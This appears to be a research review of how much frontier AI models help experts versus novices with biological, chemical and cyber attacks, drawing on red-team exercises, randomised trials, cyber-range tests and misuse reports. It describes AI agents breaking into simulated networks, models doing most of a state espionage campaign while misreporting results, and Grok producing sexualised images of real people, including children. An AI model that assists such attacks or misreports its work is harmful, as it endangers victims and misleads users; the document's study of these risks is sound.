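More than a dozen specialists, including virologists, immunologists and biosecurity researchers, also red-teamed Mythos Preview for Anthropic by exploring how someone could misuse it. Their median rating for uplift was 2 out of 4, meaning the model saved time and filled gaps. Two biology experts gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4.

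The specialists said the model could condense weeks of reading across several disciplines into one session. It was much worse at choosing between ideas. It tended to choose complicated designs over simple ones that were more likely to work, and it stated speculation as confidently as established fact.

Several of them independently said that the model "helps most where the user knows least". This makes novices and experts harder to separate, because a weapons project draws on several fields and even a leading virologist is a novice in some of them. When she asks about those fields, the help she gets is much like novice uplift, but a study that classes her as an expert will record it as expert uplift. That help could also be more dangerous than the same help given to a beginner, since she can already do the rest of the work.

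One specialist cautioned that the pattern may be partly an illusion, because people struggle to spot errors outside their own field. Suppose 3 in every 10 of the model's answers are wrong, whatever the subject. In her own field, the virologist spots those 3 and already knew 5 of the others, so she counts 2 as useful. In an unfamiliar field, she spots no errors and counts all 10 as useful, although the 3 wrong answers could ruin the project.

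Anthropic's later tests support this caution. When specialists and company scientists tested Mythos 5.1, Anthropic observed that people who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them into their plans. The errors included quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more and doses the model had guessed.

In chemistry tests of Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the more expertise users had, the more they got out of the model. This seems to contradict the specialists' remark, but both can be true. If AI improves a generalist's plan from 20 points to 50 and a specialist's from 70 to 85, the generalist has gained more but the specialist still has the better plan.

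### Later judgements

In June, Anthropic tested more directly whether AI can make up for missing specialist knowledge, using the crop disease exercise that it later repeated with Mythos 5.1. Six biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours with Mythos 5. Three were plant disease specialists, including two world-leading experts, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility.

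Anthropic considered this its strongest single piece of evidence that Mythos 5 could replace scarce specialists. But if all six teams had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. The result is some evidence that specialists with Mythos 5 have no large advantage, though this round also had no teams working without AI. When Anthropic repeated the exercise in September, the specialists came out slightly ahead.

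In another June exercise, which was closer to misuse, five teams planned a biological attack. Each team had a PhD biologist, an operational expert and a skilled AI user. Every plan had critical gaps, but the teams reported moderate to high uplift from AI at most steps. They reported less uplift in acquiring and producing the agent than in planning its use.

Anthropic's conclusions nevertheless became more worrying. In April, it thought Mythos Preview gave limited help to groups that couldn't already develop new weapons, and it was unsure how much the model would speed up groups that could. In June, it judged that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and "materially increase their chances of success". It also thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas, but not in enough to cross the CB-2 threshold.

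One such area may be computational biology. Dyno Therapeutics, which uses AI to develop gene therapies, supplied a test of RNA design. People or models study experimental measurements, then design RNA sequences that aim for the highest score. In one of its eight attempts, Mythos 5 produced a better design than any of 57 people from the top of the American job market for this work. A biologist who could not do that analysis might be able to hand it to the model. But Anthropic could not test whether the biological designs from its wider exercises would work, so its judgement about expert teams is an inference from plans, ratings and computer tests.

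By September the ratings had become hard to interpret. Biology experts again gave a median score of 2, this time for Mythos 5.1. Those who had tested both models rated it no higher than Mythos 5, though Anthropic itself saw modest gains. A score of 2 covers such a broad range that a model could improve considerably without changing the median. The ratings also depend on who gives them. Of the three chemistry experts, two thought Mythos 5.1 was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third scored it 0.

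Anthropic's November exercise with Mythos 5.2 included problems on bacteriophages and rare-earth elements, with 16 participants each. In the results Mowshowitz quotes, 13 participants on the bacteriophage problem and 14 on the rare-earth problem said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The model still exaggerated the novelty of small changes to existing work.

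These time estimates are a poor measure of progress between exercises. In June, graders had estimated that the work done with Mythos 5 would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, nearly five times the November estimate for a newer model. The tasks were different, and nobody checked the estimates by doing either task without AI. Programmers in METR's first trial badly misjudged AI's effect on their own speed, so graders may also misjudge how long work would have taken someone else. Mowshowitz doubted that this way of testing would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it mattered.

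### Evidence from elsewhere

OpenAI ran an early trial in 2024 with 50 PhD-level biologists and 50 students, some of whom could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a 10-point scale, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of answers by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, and completeness by 0.82 points for the experts and 0.41 for the students. The experts appeared to gain more, but neither group's improvement was statistically significant, and GPT-4 is now far out of date.

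AI might also lead experts to a danger that nobody has published. Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, could test this because he knew of a forthcoming report on mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Before the report came out, he asked biologists with graduate training to predict what would happen if someone released such bacteria. The ten who used a version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 were not significantly more accurate than those who used web search, and the model's false statements misled some of the ten.

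Such a test is hard to repeat because it needs a secret that is about to become public. But it avoids a common weakness of expert trials, since neither the participants nor the model could look up the answer. Newer models might do much better, but they have remained weak at original ideas in Anthropic's exercises, which is a reason to doubt that they can find new threats as well as they summarise known ones.

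Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute have mostly compared AI's performance with that of experts, which doesn't show how much AI helps experts. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored far above expert virologists on a difficult virology test, and the institute reported in 2025 that models had overtaken PhD-level scientists at troubleshooting experiments. OpenAI's results were more mixed, with GPT-5.3 Codex scoring 43.8 per cent on a test of laboratory protocols, below the experts' 54 per cent.

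A model can outscore an expert on a test and still add little to the expert's work, because the expert may already know the answers that matter for a particular project or may ignore good advice. A model that scores below experts overall could still help a particular expert by providing the one piece of information they lack.

### How to measure uplift in experts

Anthropic's specialists could generally produce largely feasible catastrophe scenarios without AI, so the company relied on their ratings of how much the AI helped rather than on how feasible their plans were. Measuring how long they took or how many errors they made would have been less subjective.

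Experts are also scarce and differ greatly in ability. Suppose their protocols have a standard deviation of 2 critical failures. With 12 people in one group and 6 in the other, as in the April trial, the standard error of the difference between the groups is

$$2 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{12} + \tfrac{1}{6}} = 1 .$$

The 95 per cent interval then extends about 2 failures on either side of the estimate. If AI prevented one critical failure for the average biologist, a trial this small would usually fail to detect the effect.

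A crossover design would help separate the effect of AI from differences in skill between experts. Each expert would do one task with AI and a similar task without it, and researchers would compare the two results. Half the experts would use AI first and half would use it second. Researchers would also randomly choose which task each person did with AI, in case one was easier. A brilliant virologist would probably do well on both tasks, so her skill wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of AI.

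Let $\rho$ be the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. For the same precision, the number of people needed is

$$\frac{\text{people in a crossover trial}}{\text{people in a two-group trial}} = \frac{1-\rho}{2}.$$

If 70 per cent of the variation in results comes from differences between experts, testing 15 experts both with and without AI could provide as much information as dividing 100 experts into two equal groups. In METR's first programming trial, each programmer also worked both with and without AI.

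In a crossover trial, someone who uses AI first may learn things that help with the second task, done without AI, which would make AI look less useful than it is. Researchers can check for this by comparing people who did the tasks in different orders, but a small trial gives them little data to compare. Two tasks of 16 hours each also take up four working days of an expert's time, and finding two equally difficult tasks is hard. As METR discovered, some people may now refuse to work without AI.

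### The missing laboratory trial

By mid-2026, nobody seemed to have published a controlled trial of experts using AI in a wet lab. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that a model had suggested improvements to a cloning method, but that experiment tested the model's suggestions, not whether scientists achieved more with AI than without it.

This is a serious gap because the obstacles that remain for experts may be in the laboratory. A trained biologist can already do the basic handling that took up much of the novices' eight weeks. AI might help her work out why an experiment failed, a skill that SecureBio's scientists thought could take years to learn. It might also waste her time with plausible but wrong explanations. Tests of written plans can't show whether the help would outweigh the wasted time.

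A trial using harmless organisms could measure how many working days experts need to get a difficult method working, and whether AI helps them through problems that would otherwise make them give up. Researchers may not need to recruit people specially for it, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a recently expanded programme through which organisations doing biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. If Anthropic gave approved laboratories access at randomly chosen times, researchers could compare those that already had the model with those still waiting.

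## Who gains most from AI in hacking experiments?

Hacking trials are easier to run than biology trials. Researchers can build practice networks for people to attack legally, and they know at once whether an attack has worked. Many experiments use capture-the-flag challenges, in which participants must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. In 2025 researchers mostly tested people who had a chatbot to advise them. By 2026 they were also handing whole attacks to AI agents, and the results were very different.

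### RAND's trial of chatbots

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps hackers below expert level. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 participants, run between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the participants could use AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

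The participants ranged from novices to people with technical backgrounds who were less skilled than professional hackers. The trial therefore compares novices with partly skilled people and can't show how much experts gain. Everyone worked on three attack chains, each a series of questions that led from a first step to a complete attack.

Hardly anyone completed the two harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI appeared to help novices more than technical participants. It also appeared to speed novices up more on the challenges they finished.

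| Apparent effect of AI | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the easiest chain | 18 percentage points more | 5 percentage points more |
| Speed, among people who completed a challenge | 2.2 times faster | 1.4 times faster |

The differences in speed were not statistically significant, and neither were most of the differences in completion. A trial of this size was unlikely to show which tier gains more from AI. If it had two equal tiers, each with about 39 people who had AI and 39 who did not, and about half of them succeeded, the 95 per cent interval for each tier's uplift would extend about 22 points either side of the estimate. The interval for the difference between the two tiers' uplift would extend about 31 points either side, and the difference in the table is only 13.

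The chains were also either too easy or too hard to show how much AI helped the technical participants. If most of them could complete the easiest chain without help, they had little room to improve on it. AI was not good enough to get them through the others. A chain of intermediate difficulty might have shown them gaining at least as much as the novices.

The speed figures have a different problem, because they cover only people who finished. If AI helped some slow novices finish who would otherwise have given up, they lowered the AI group's average speed, and the true gain in speed could be larger than the measured one.

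Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse at least one request, and 40 per cent of that half needed three or more follow-up messages. Aguirre and colleagues concluded that refusals made participants less efficient. Active Site's novices, by contrast, used models without the usual filters. The uplift in hacking might have been somewhat larger without refusals.

### Help with getting started

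AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain, which Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave people some combination of basic skills and the motivation to continue, rather than simply making them better at every step. Active Site's novices also got their clearest help at the start of a task.

Onboarding affects the number of attackers because many people curious about hacking probably give up early. Suppose 1,000 of them try an attack with three stages. One in ten gets through the first stage, one in five of those the second, and one in twenty of those the third, so we would expect one success. If AI triples the share who get through the first stage and does nothing else, 300 people reach the second stage instead of 100, and the expected number of successes rises to three.

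That calculation assumes that the newcomers are as good at the later stages as the people who would have reached those stages anyway. They may well be worse, since they needed help with the easy part. On RAND's harder chains, the chance of finishing was close to zero, so tripling the number of starters would have added almost no finishers.

Over a longer period, AI might turn some novices into partly skilled attackers, because someone who would have quit on the first evening may instead practise for a year. A short trial can't show how often this happens. In line with this concern, RAND advises companies' security teams to keep fixing known flaws and to prepare for attackers who persist for longer.

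The trial also can't show whether AI leads people to start hacking, because its participants had already agreed to try it and had permission. Outside a trial, a beginner has to choose a victim and risk prosecution, and an AI that explains the first step well doesn't help with either. Criminologists expect small obstacles to deter weakly committed people, who are also the people an easier start would attract.

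### Testing a model and testing a person

Much of the evidence on hacking comes from benchmarks, which test what a model can do without a human user. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues tested models from mid-2025 both with and without human users. "Script kiddies" are opportunistic, low-skilled attackers who traditionally rely on tools that other people wrote.

The benchmark has eight tasks that such a person might realistically attempt with few resources. Che and colleagues broke each task into steps, and experts checked that the steps were feasible. They asked ten models from four families to write code for the steps. Most of the models produced functionally complete code. The models rarely refused, although they identified the safety concerns in a separate test.

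These results show what help was available, but a novice still has to use it. The benchmark supplied a sound plan for each task, while someone working alone has to devise the plan, use the code and work out why it fails. The RAND participants also had to write their own requests, and they were refused much more often. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different tasks and models, but a benchmark with prepared requests could easily underestimate how often safeguards hinder a beginner.

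For this reason, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety research relies too much on fixed benchmarks and on experts probing models for weaknesses, and that researchers should measure uplift in people instead.

Che and colleagues ran a small test of this kind with 38 novices, who made 101 attempts at the eight tasks. People with AI-written code got 0.88 steps further on average than people with only the internet (95 per cent interval 0.16 to 1.71), and they completed more steps on seven of the eight tasks. A second analysis, which treated each task as a separate small study, estimated a 59 per cent chance that a randomly chosen person with the code would do better than one without it. The interval for that estimate was 46 to 72 per cent, which includes 50 per cent, or no effect.

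Among participants who did tasks both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47 per cent of the gap between themselves and the top performers. This resembles the levelling that economists have found in some ordinary jobs, but AI may not have caused all of it. If the ranking depended on scores without AI, some people would have ranked low because of a bad day or an unsuitable task, and would have improved on their next attempt anyway. All the participants were novices, so the result is about differences among beginners.

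Together, the two studies make it plausible that mid-2025 models helped weaker hackers more than stronger ones, at least with easy tasks and first steps, but neither study comes close to proving it.

### Experienced teams

In one competition, however, elite teams gained most from AI. Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, analysed a three-day contest with 36 challenges in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* that AI-assisted teams overall completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks in the same time. Elite teams produced up to 4.1 times as much, while less skilled teams did worse with AI.

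The phrase "up to" means these are the largest gains, and typical ones may have been much smaller. Hack The Box also did not run a randomised trial, so the teams that used AI may have differed from the rest in other ways. For instance, a team that had spent months building its own agent would probably have been unusually good at hacking too.

Still, the result is a reason not to generalise from RAND's easiest chain. Contestants with dozens of challenges have to decide which to attempt and when to abandon an approach that isn't working. An experienced team can notice that its agent has spent an hour on a false lead, while a weak team may let it carry on. The business owners in Kenya also needed judgement to benefit from AI, and those who had been struggling did worse with it.

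Security professionals have reported even larger gains from newer models. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that the best models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into systems) in under three weeks, which would be at least a seventeenfold gain in speed. This is the company's estimate of its own work, and authorised testers have advantages that criminals lack. But skilled attackers do much of the same work, so there is little reason to think that only novices gain.

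### When the agent does the work

RAND soon found that its trial was out of date. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running models publicly available in April 2026. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. People in the original trial had eight hours and a chatbot, and even those with some cybersecurity background found the harder challenges very difficult.

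No novices took part in this second test. RAND's researchers wrote the prompts, which contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and stepped in only when a process got stuck. A beginner might have trouble installing the agent, though a chatbot could help with that. The models had also improved since the trial, so the test can't separate the effect of better models from the effect of letting the AI act on its own. The distinction hardly matters in practice, because an attacker would get both improvements together.

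This result makes uplift a less informative way to compare novices with technical people. Suppose 2 per cent of novices and 10 per cent of technical people could complete a hard attack chain unaided, and an agent can now complete it for anyone who asks. Novices gain 98 percentage points and technical people gain 90, but the two groups are now equally capable of that attack. Anthropic's analysis of coding sessions found that users who understood the task still did better with an agent than those who didn't, but those users chose their own goals, whereas RAND's challenges specified the goal and the target.

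Models have since become considerably better at hacking. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index to assess Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations in April. Epoch AI estimated that the model was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. It put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead.

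Most of those benchmarks measure exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws. After some companies had started using the model to check their software, serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations rose to 142 per cent above their 2025 average in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for this work, so the companies may have found more flaws because they were looking harder. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used and heavily checked program.

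Who gains depends partly on whether AI helps to find flaws or to exploit them. Anyone can read a public notice about a flaw that software owners have been slow to fix, but exploiting the flaw used to require a skilled programmer or a tool written by one. A model that exploits flaws well supplies the skill that a script kiddie lacks. Epoch AI also thought that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than earlier models and was better at judging how serious a flaw was. Novices can't easily check these judgments, so a more accurate model reduces the need for an expert user. For experts, the same improvement mostly saves time.

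AISI has since tested models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an AI must attack from start to finish. These are closer to a real attack than separate challenges because a model that fails at one stage can't reach the next. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from AISI, reported the most significant improvement on these multi-step attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that represents a small, weakly defended company network.

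By December, two of OpenAI's models had completed a much harder range, which AISI had spent five months building. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the range as a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, a news report on the test, a successful attack by GPT-6.2 Astra typically cost $168, and the fastest took just over five hours.

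When no user is involved, access to the model matters more than skill. AISI had switched off the safeguards that members of the public would face. Users of open-weight models could avoid those safeguards, but KBY Technologies reports that AISI estimates these models trail the best ones by four to six months. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) argues that smaller, freely available models are already just as good, particularly when used in groups. AISI's estimate seems better supported for the hardest attacks, given that even GPT-5.6 Sol could not complete Zero Energy.

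Skill could still matter for the parts of an attack that the ranges leave out. Zero Energy had no security team to notice the intrusion and respond, and no real users or cloud systems. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. An experienced criminal may know which victims will pay, how to avoid attention and how to move the money afterwards. To measure how much this expertise helps, researchers would have to give novices and professionals the same agent and have them attack networks with active defenders. Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding such defenders, though they warn that they would make tests much more complicated and expensive.

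### The NCSC's forecasts by type of attacker

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has been forecasting who would gain from AI since before most of these experiments. In January 2024, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* rated the uplift the NCSC expected for three groups of attackers by 2025, on a scale from "minimal" through "moderate" and "uplift" to "significant".

| Part of an attack | Most capable states | Other capable states, companies that sell to states, organised crime | Less skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, political hackers |
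|---|---|---|---|
| Researching targets | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Deceiving people, stealing passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Making malicious software | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
| Moving through a network | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Taking data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The NCSC thus expected AI to help the least skilled group most with getting into systems, and not at all with moving around once inside. It expected advanced uses of AI to remain limited to attackers with money, good data for training their own AI, and expertise in both AI and hacking.

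RAND's trial broadly fits the NCSC's forecast for novices, since AI helped them most at the start and they still couldn't complete the harder attack chains. But the trial covered technical attacks, while the NCSC expected the largest gains in deceiving people. Neither RAND nor Che and colleagues provide much evidence about those gains.

In May 2025 the NCSC focused more on software flaws. It expected AI to increase attacks on systems whose owners had not installed security fixes, and noted that attackers were already exploiting newly announced flaws within days. It thought AI's help with unknown flaws would go to attackers who could adapt or build AI models.

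The experiments of 2026 support the first of these forecasts more clearly than the second. Claude Code's success on RAND's challenges suggests that unskilled people can now attack many neglected systems. Mythos Preview and the Astra models show that attackers can get advanced help from general models built by companies, without building or adapting a model themselves. In 2024, the NCSC had seen a realistic possibility that expertise and resources would matter less as better models spread.

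Zero Energy is also evidence against the NCSC's 2025 judgement that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. It doesn't strictly refute that judgement, because a simulated network without defenders is not a live target.

*The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the NCSC's 2026 annual review, predicts that through 2028 AI will probably not change what attackers want but is highly likely to make them faster, more efficient and able to work on a larger scale. This prediction is more about AI strengthening existing attackers than creating new ones. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agency considers it highly likely that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in hacking by 2028. The agency regards China as the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure.

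The experiments didn't test any state's hackers, so they provide little support for ranking states first. The ranking is still reasonable, because states can combine a model with stolen data, trained staff and years of preparation. But the most successful methods in the year to August 2026 were still familiar ones that don't require a state's resources, such as exploiting known flaws in internet-connected systems, using stolen login details and deception.

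After the Zero Energy result in December, the NCSC told organisations that any analysis of their hacking risk done in 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. As quoted by KBY Technologies, the NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those below recognised security standards. It expected models with similar abilities to become freely downloadable during 2027. It also cautioned that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into well-defended organisations, and it thought defenders could probably detect such attacks. A skilled operator might therefore still be much better at avoiding detection than a novice with the same model.

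## Who is using AI for crime and attacks so far?

Hacking trials measure what people can do with AI when researchers ask them to try. Evidence of what criminals actually do with it comes mainly from their own conversations and from companies that catch them. Conversations on open forums suggest that beginners have got little from AI, but companies describe small groups, and sometimes one person, using it to attack dozens of organisations.

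### What criminals tell one another

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for discussions of AI. They found 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 10, 2025. They sorted the threads by topic with software and read 3,203 closely.

Most of the people who found AI useful for coding could already code. They divided a job into ordinary steps and could tell when an answer was wrong. One user warned that beginners wouldn't know which part of their code had broken, or how to ask the model to fix it. The favourable accounts were largely about day jobs and hobby projects rather than crime.

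Beginners were excited about "dark AI" chatbots, which sellers advertised as unrestricted and built for crime, and many asked for free access. But Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had learned to hack from these products or used them to build working tools. People who said they had developed one of the best-known products admitted that it was little more than an unrestricted chatbot.

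Hughes and colleagues think AI made so little difference because crime-as-a-service already let beginners buy other people's skill. Skilled criminals found it more profitable to run their tools themselves and charge for the service than to sell tools that customers struggled to use. Today one group may specialise in breaking into computers and sell the access to another, while a third rents out networks of hijacked machines. Ready-made scripts, some of them free, also circulate on the forums. A beginner with a working script gains little from asking a chatbot to write another.

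The choice of baseline therefore matters. Suppose that out of 100 beginners, 2 can carry out an attack with only a search engine, 10 can with a chatbot, and 30 can with a rented service. A trial comparing the chatbot with the search engine would find an uplift of 8 percentage points. But if the 10 who succeed with the chatbot could all have succeeded with the service, the chatbot adds no new attackers.

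Coding also wasn't what held most criminal businesses back, since they depend more on administration, customer service and getting money out without losing it. Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion of AI agents doing this work. They also found that newcomers come to the forums for knowledge but also for company and status, which a chatbot can't easily replace.

AI most clearly affected schemes that already relied on automation, such as spam websites that earn advertising money, social media bots and some romance scams. Even in these schemes, people spent a lot of time editing the AI's output.

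The forums in the study were open to anyone, so the results don't cover invitation-only groups, organised crime or state hackers. The threads also end four months before the agents that solved RAND's hacking challenges in under an hour. Anyone who finds a profitable use for AI has good reason to keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that real gains would have produced a market in tools and tutorials, as earlier innovations did. That is a good argument against a large hidden change among small-time criminals, but it barely applies to professionals who never used open forums.

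More recent posts suggest such a market may be starting to form. *AI in the underground*, by the security company Sophos, reports an increase since January 2026 in offers to hire or work with people who know how to use AI. Sellers also advertised realistic voice bots for telephone fraud and tools for making fake online personas. Sophos didn't check whether the products worked, and some sellers may have just added "AI" to the name of an old product. If the products do work, beginners may get AI the way they got earlier tools, by paying a specialist who understands it.

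### States and professional criminals

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms a few break-ins.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, such as mapping networks and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and its human operator for two to ten minutes.

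These attackers were already experts, and AI mainly saved them labour. If people did only 10 to 20 per cent of the work, the same staff could in theory run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Most of the attacks on the 30 targets also seem to have failed. Hughes and colleagues cite a rebuttal that points to this high failure rate and questions whether the efficiency gains mattered much. But a spy agency may be satisfied with a few successes if they include the right targets.

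Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group Anthropic linked to the Russian espionage group Midnight Blizzard targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them connected with Ukraine. The group's AI agents monitored whether security products had detected its malware and rewrote it if they had. Rewriting detected malware used to take attackers time and skilled work, so automating it weakens one of the defenders' main ways of slowing them down.

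Other cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. In one breach, they went from first access to bulk theft within hours. In another, they broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The operators often gave the AI a general goal and let it work out the details, and they may not have understood the systems they were stealing from. They were experienced at extortion, but AI seems to have supplied some of the technical knowledge as well as the speed.

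Some members of a Chinese-speaking group better fit the description of partly skilled actors. Two were undergraduates at a university school of computing. One had been an intern at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking at another. The group targeted about fifty organisations, and one of its automated workflows found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in a month. Its members built elaborate software, but they built it around commercial models, whereas the NCSC had expected such work to require adapted or purpose-built ones.

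### Intruders with little skill

The best-documented case of a weak attacker working at scale comes from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking person or small group that broke into more than 600 FortiGate devices, which control access to organisations' networks, in over 55 countries. The break-ins took place between January 11 and February 18, 2026, averaging about 15 a day.

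AWS rated the attacker's own technical ability as low to medium. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks, write tools and get suggestions for what to do inside a victim's network. The attacker looked for devices exposed to the internet that had weak passwords and no second login check, and none of the break-ins required a flaw in the devices themselves.

Such an attack can succeed even if nearly every attempt fails. If one device in a thousand has a password that is easy to guess, an attacker who uses a program to try 600,000 devices, too many to try by hand, will get into 600.

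The attacker did some serious damage, stealing complete databases of login details from several organisations. But they couldn't adapt when a network differed from the AI's plan. If the software was up to date or the usual method failed, they generally moved on to an easier victim. AI greatly increased the number of organisations this person could attack, but it didn't give them the judgement needed to break into a well-defended one.

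AWS thinks an operation of this size would previously have needed a much larger and more skilled team, and the number and variety of custom tools support that view. But criminals were searching for weak passwords on a large scale long before AI, and without AI this attacker might have bought a ready-made tool. The case shows that someone with limited skill can run a large campaign with AI, but we don't know how large this one would have been otherwise.

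Anthropic goes further and says that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". In one of its examples, a single French-speaking activist used Claude in the spring of 2026 to target 42 political parties, media outlets and other organisations. The activist broke into at least 14 of them and built a searchable website that exposed people linked to a political movement.

This is strong evidence that one person can now do a team's work, but weaker evidence that the person was a novice, because Anthropic doesn't establish what the activist could do without AI. The activist built specialised software and, with Claude's help, exploited an undocumented flaw. A capable programmer using AI could have left much the same traces as a beginner who relied on it heavily.

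### Weapons and biology

Anthropic identified a group in northern Yemen that was developing a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic design. The group had hardware and knew how to work with it, but used Claude Code in place of human software engineers to write guidance software. It ran several copies of the model at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code.

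These people weren't novices, and AI mainly helped them by filling a gap in a neighbouring field, as it did for the biologists who used it to plan work outside their speciality. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), published the same month, makes it more plausible that a model could fill such a gap. In its tests, models completed some military and intelligence tasks that only a few highly trained people could do before.

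The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever had a working weapon in service. But before the company banned its accounts, the group had built simulation software that runs without Claude, so it kept some of what it had gained.

Anthropic describes five cases of biology research that could contribute to weapons as well as medicine. All involved working scientists, and the company doesn't claim that any of them intended harm. One researcher planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals used older models for help with data and study design, which Anthropic judged to be mainly clerical. Another had a newer model draft a complete grant application on poxviruses in about an hour.

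These cases suggest that AI is speeding up trained scientists, but they don't show that novices are less active. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity connected with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Such a search finds trained scientists whether or not untrained people are trying to misuse the same models.

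### Sexualised images of real people

AI has removed the need for skill most completely in making fake sexual images. People who couldn't edit photographs used to ask someone who could. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examines a forum board where users posted pictures of people and asked others to turn them into sexual images, at first with Photoshop and more recently with AI. In its sample of posts, 86 per cent were such requests. By 2023 there were also paid services, and Hughes and colleagues quote one seller who charged $1 a picture.

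The person making the request still depended on somebody else's skill and willingness. That changed in the last days of 2025, when huge numbers of users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had an account on X that publicly posted the altered image when a user asked in ordinary words.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from December 31, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the nine days before. They conservatively estimate that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women.

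The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, arrived at a higher figure of about 3 million sexualised images over 11 days, including images of men and children. It examined a random sample of 20,000 images and applied the results to the total, which Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives as 4.6 million. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, so the estimate for all the images is

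$$\frac{101}{20{,}000} \times 4.6 \text{ million} \approx 23{,}000 .$$

The sample contained 101 cases, so sampling error alone means the true figure could be from about 19,000 to 28,000. The total of 3 million depends more on how "sexualised" is defined, because the group included pictures of people in underwear or swimwear. Neither estimate shows how many of the people pictured had consented, although the surge came from users altering photographs of real women and children.

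For comparison, Conger and colleagues note that one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos held 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023. A video took more work to make than a picture, so the two counts aren't equivalent, but the difference in scale is still enormous.

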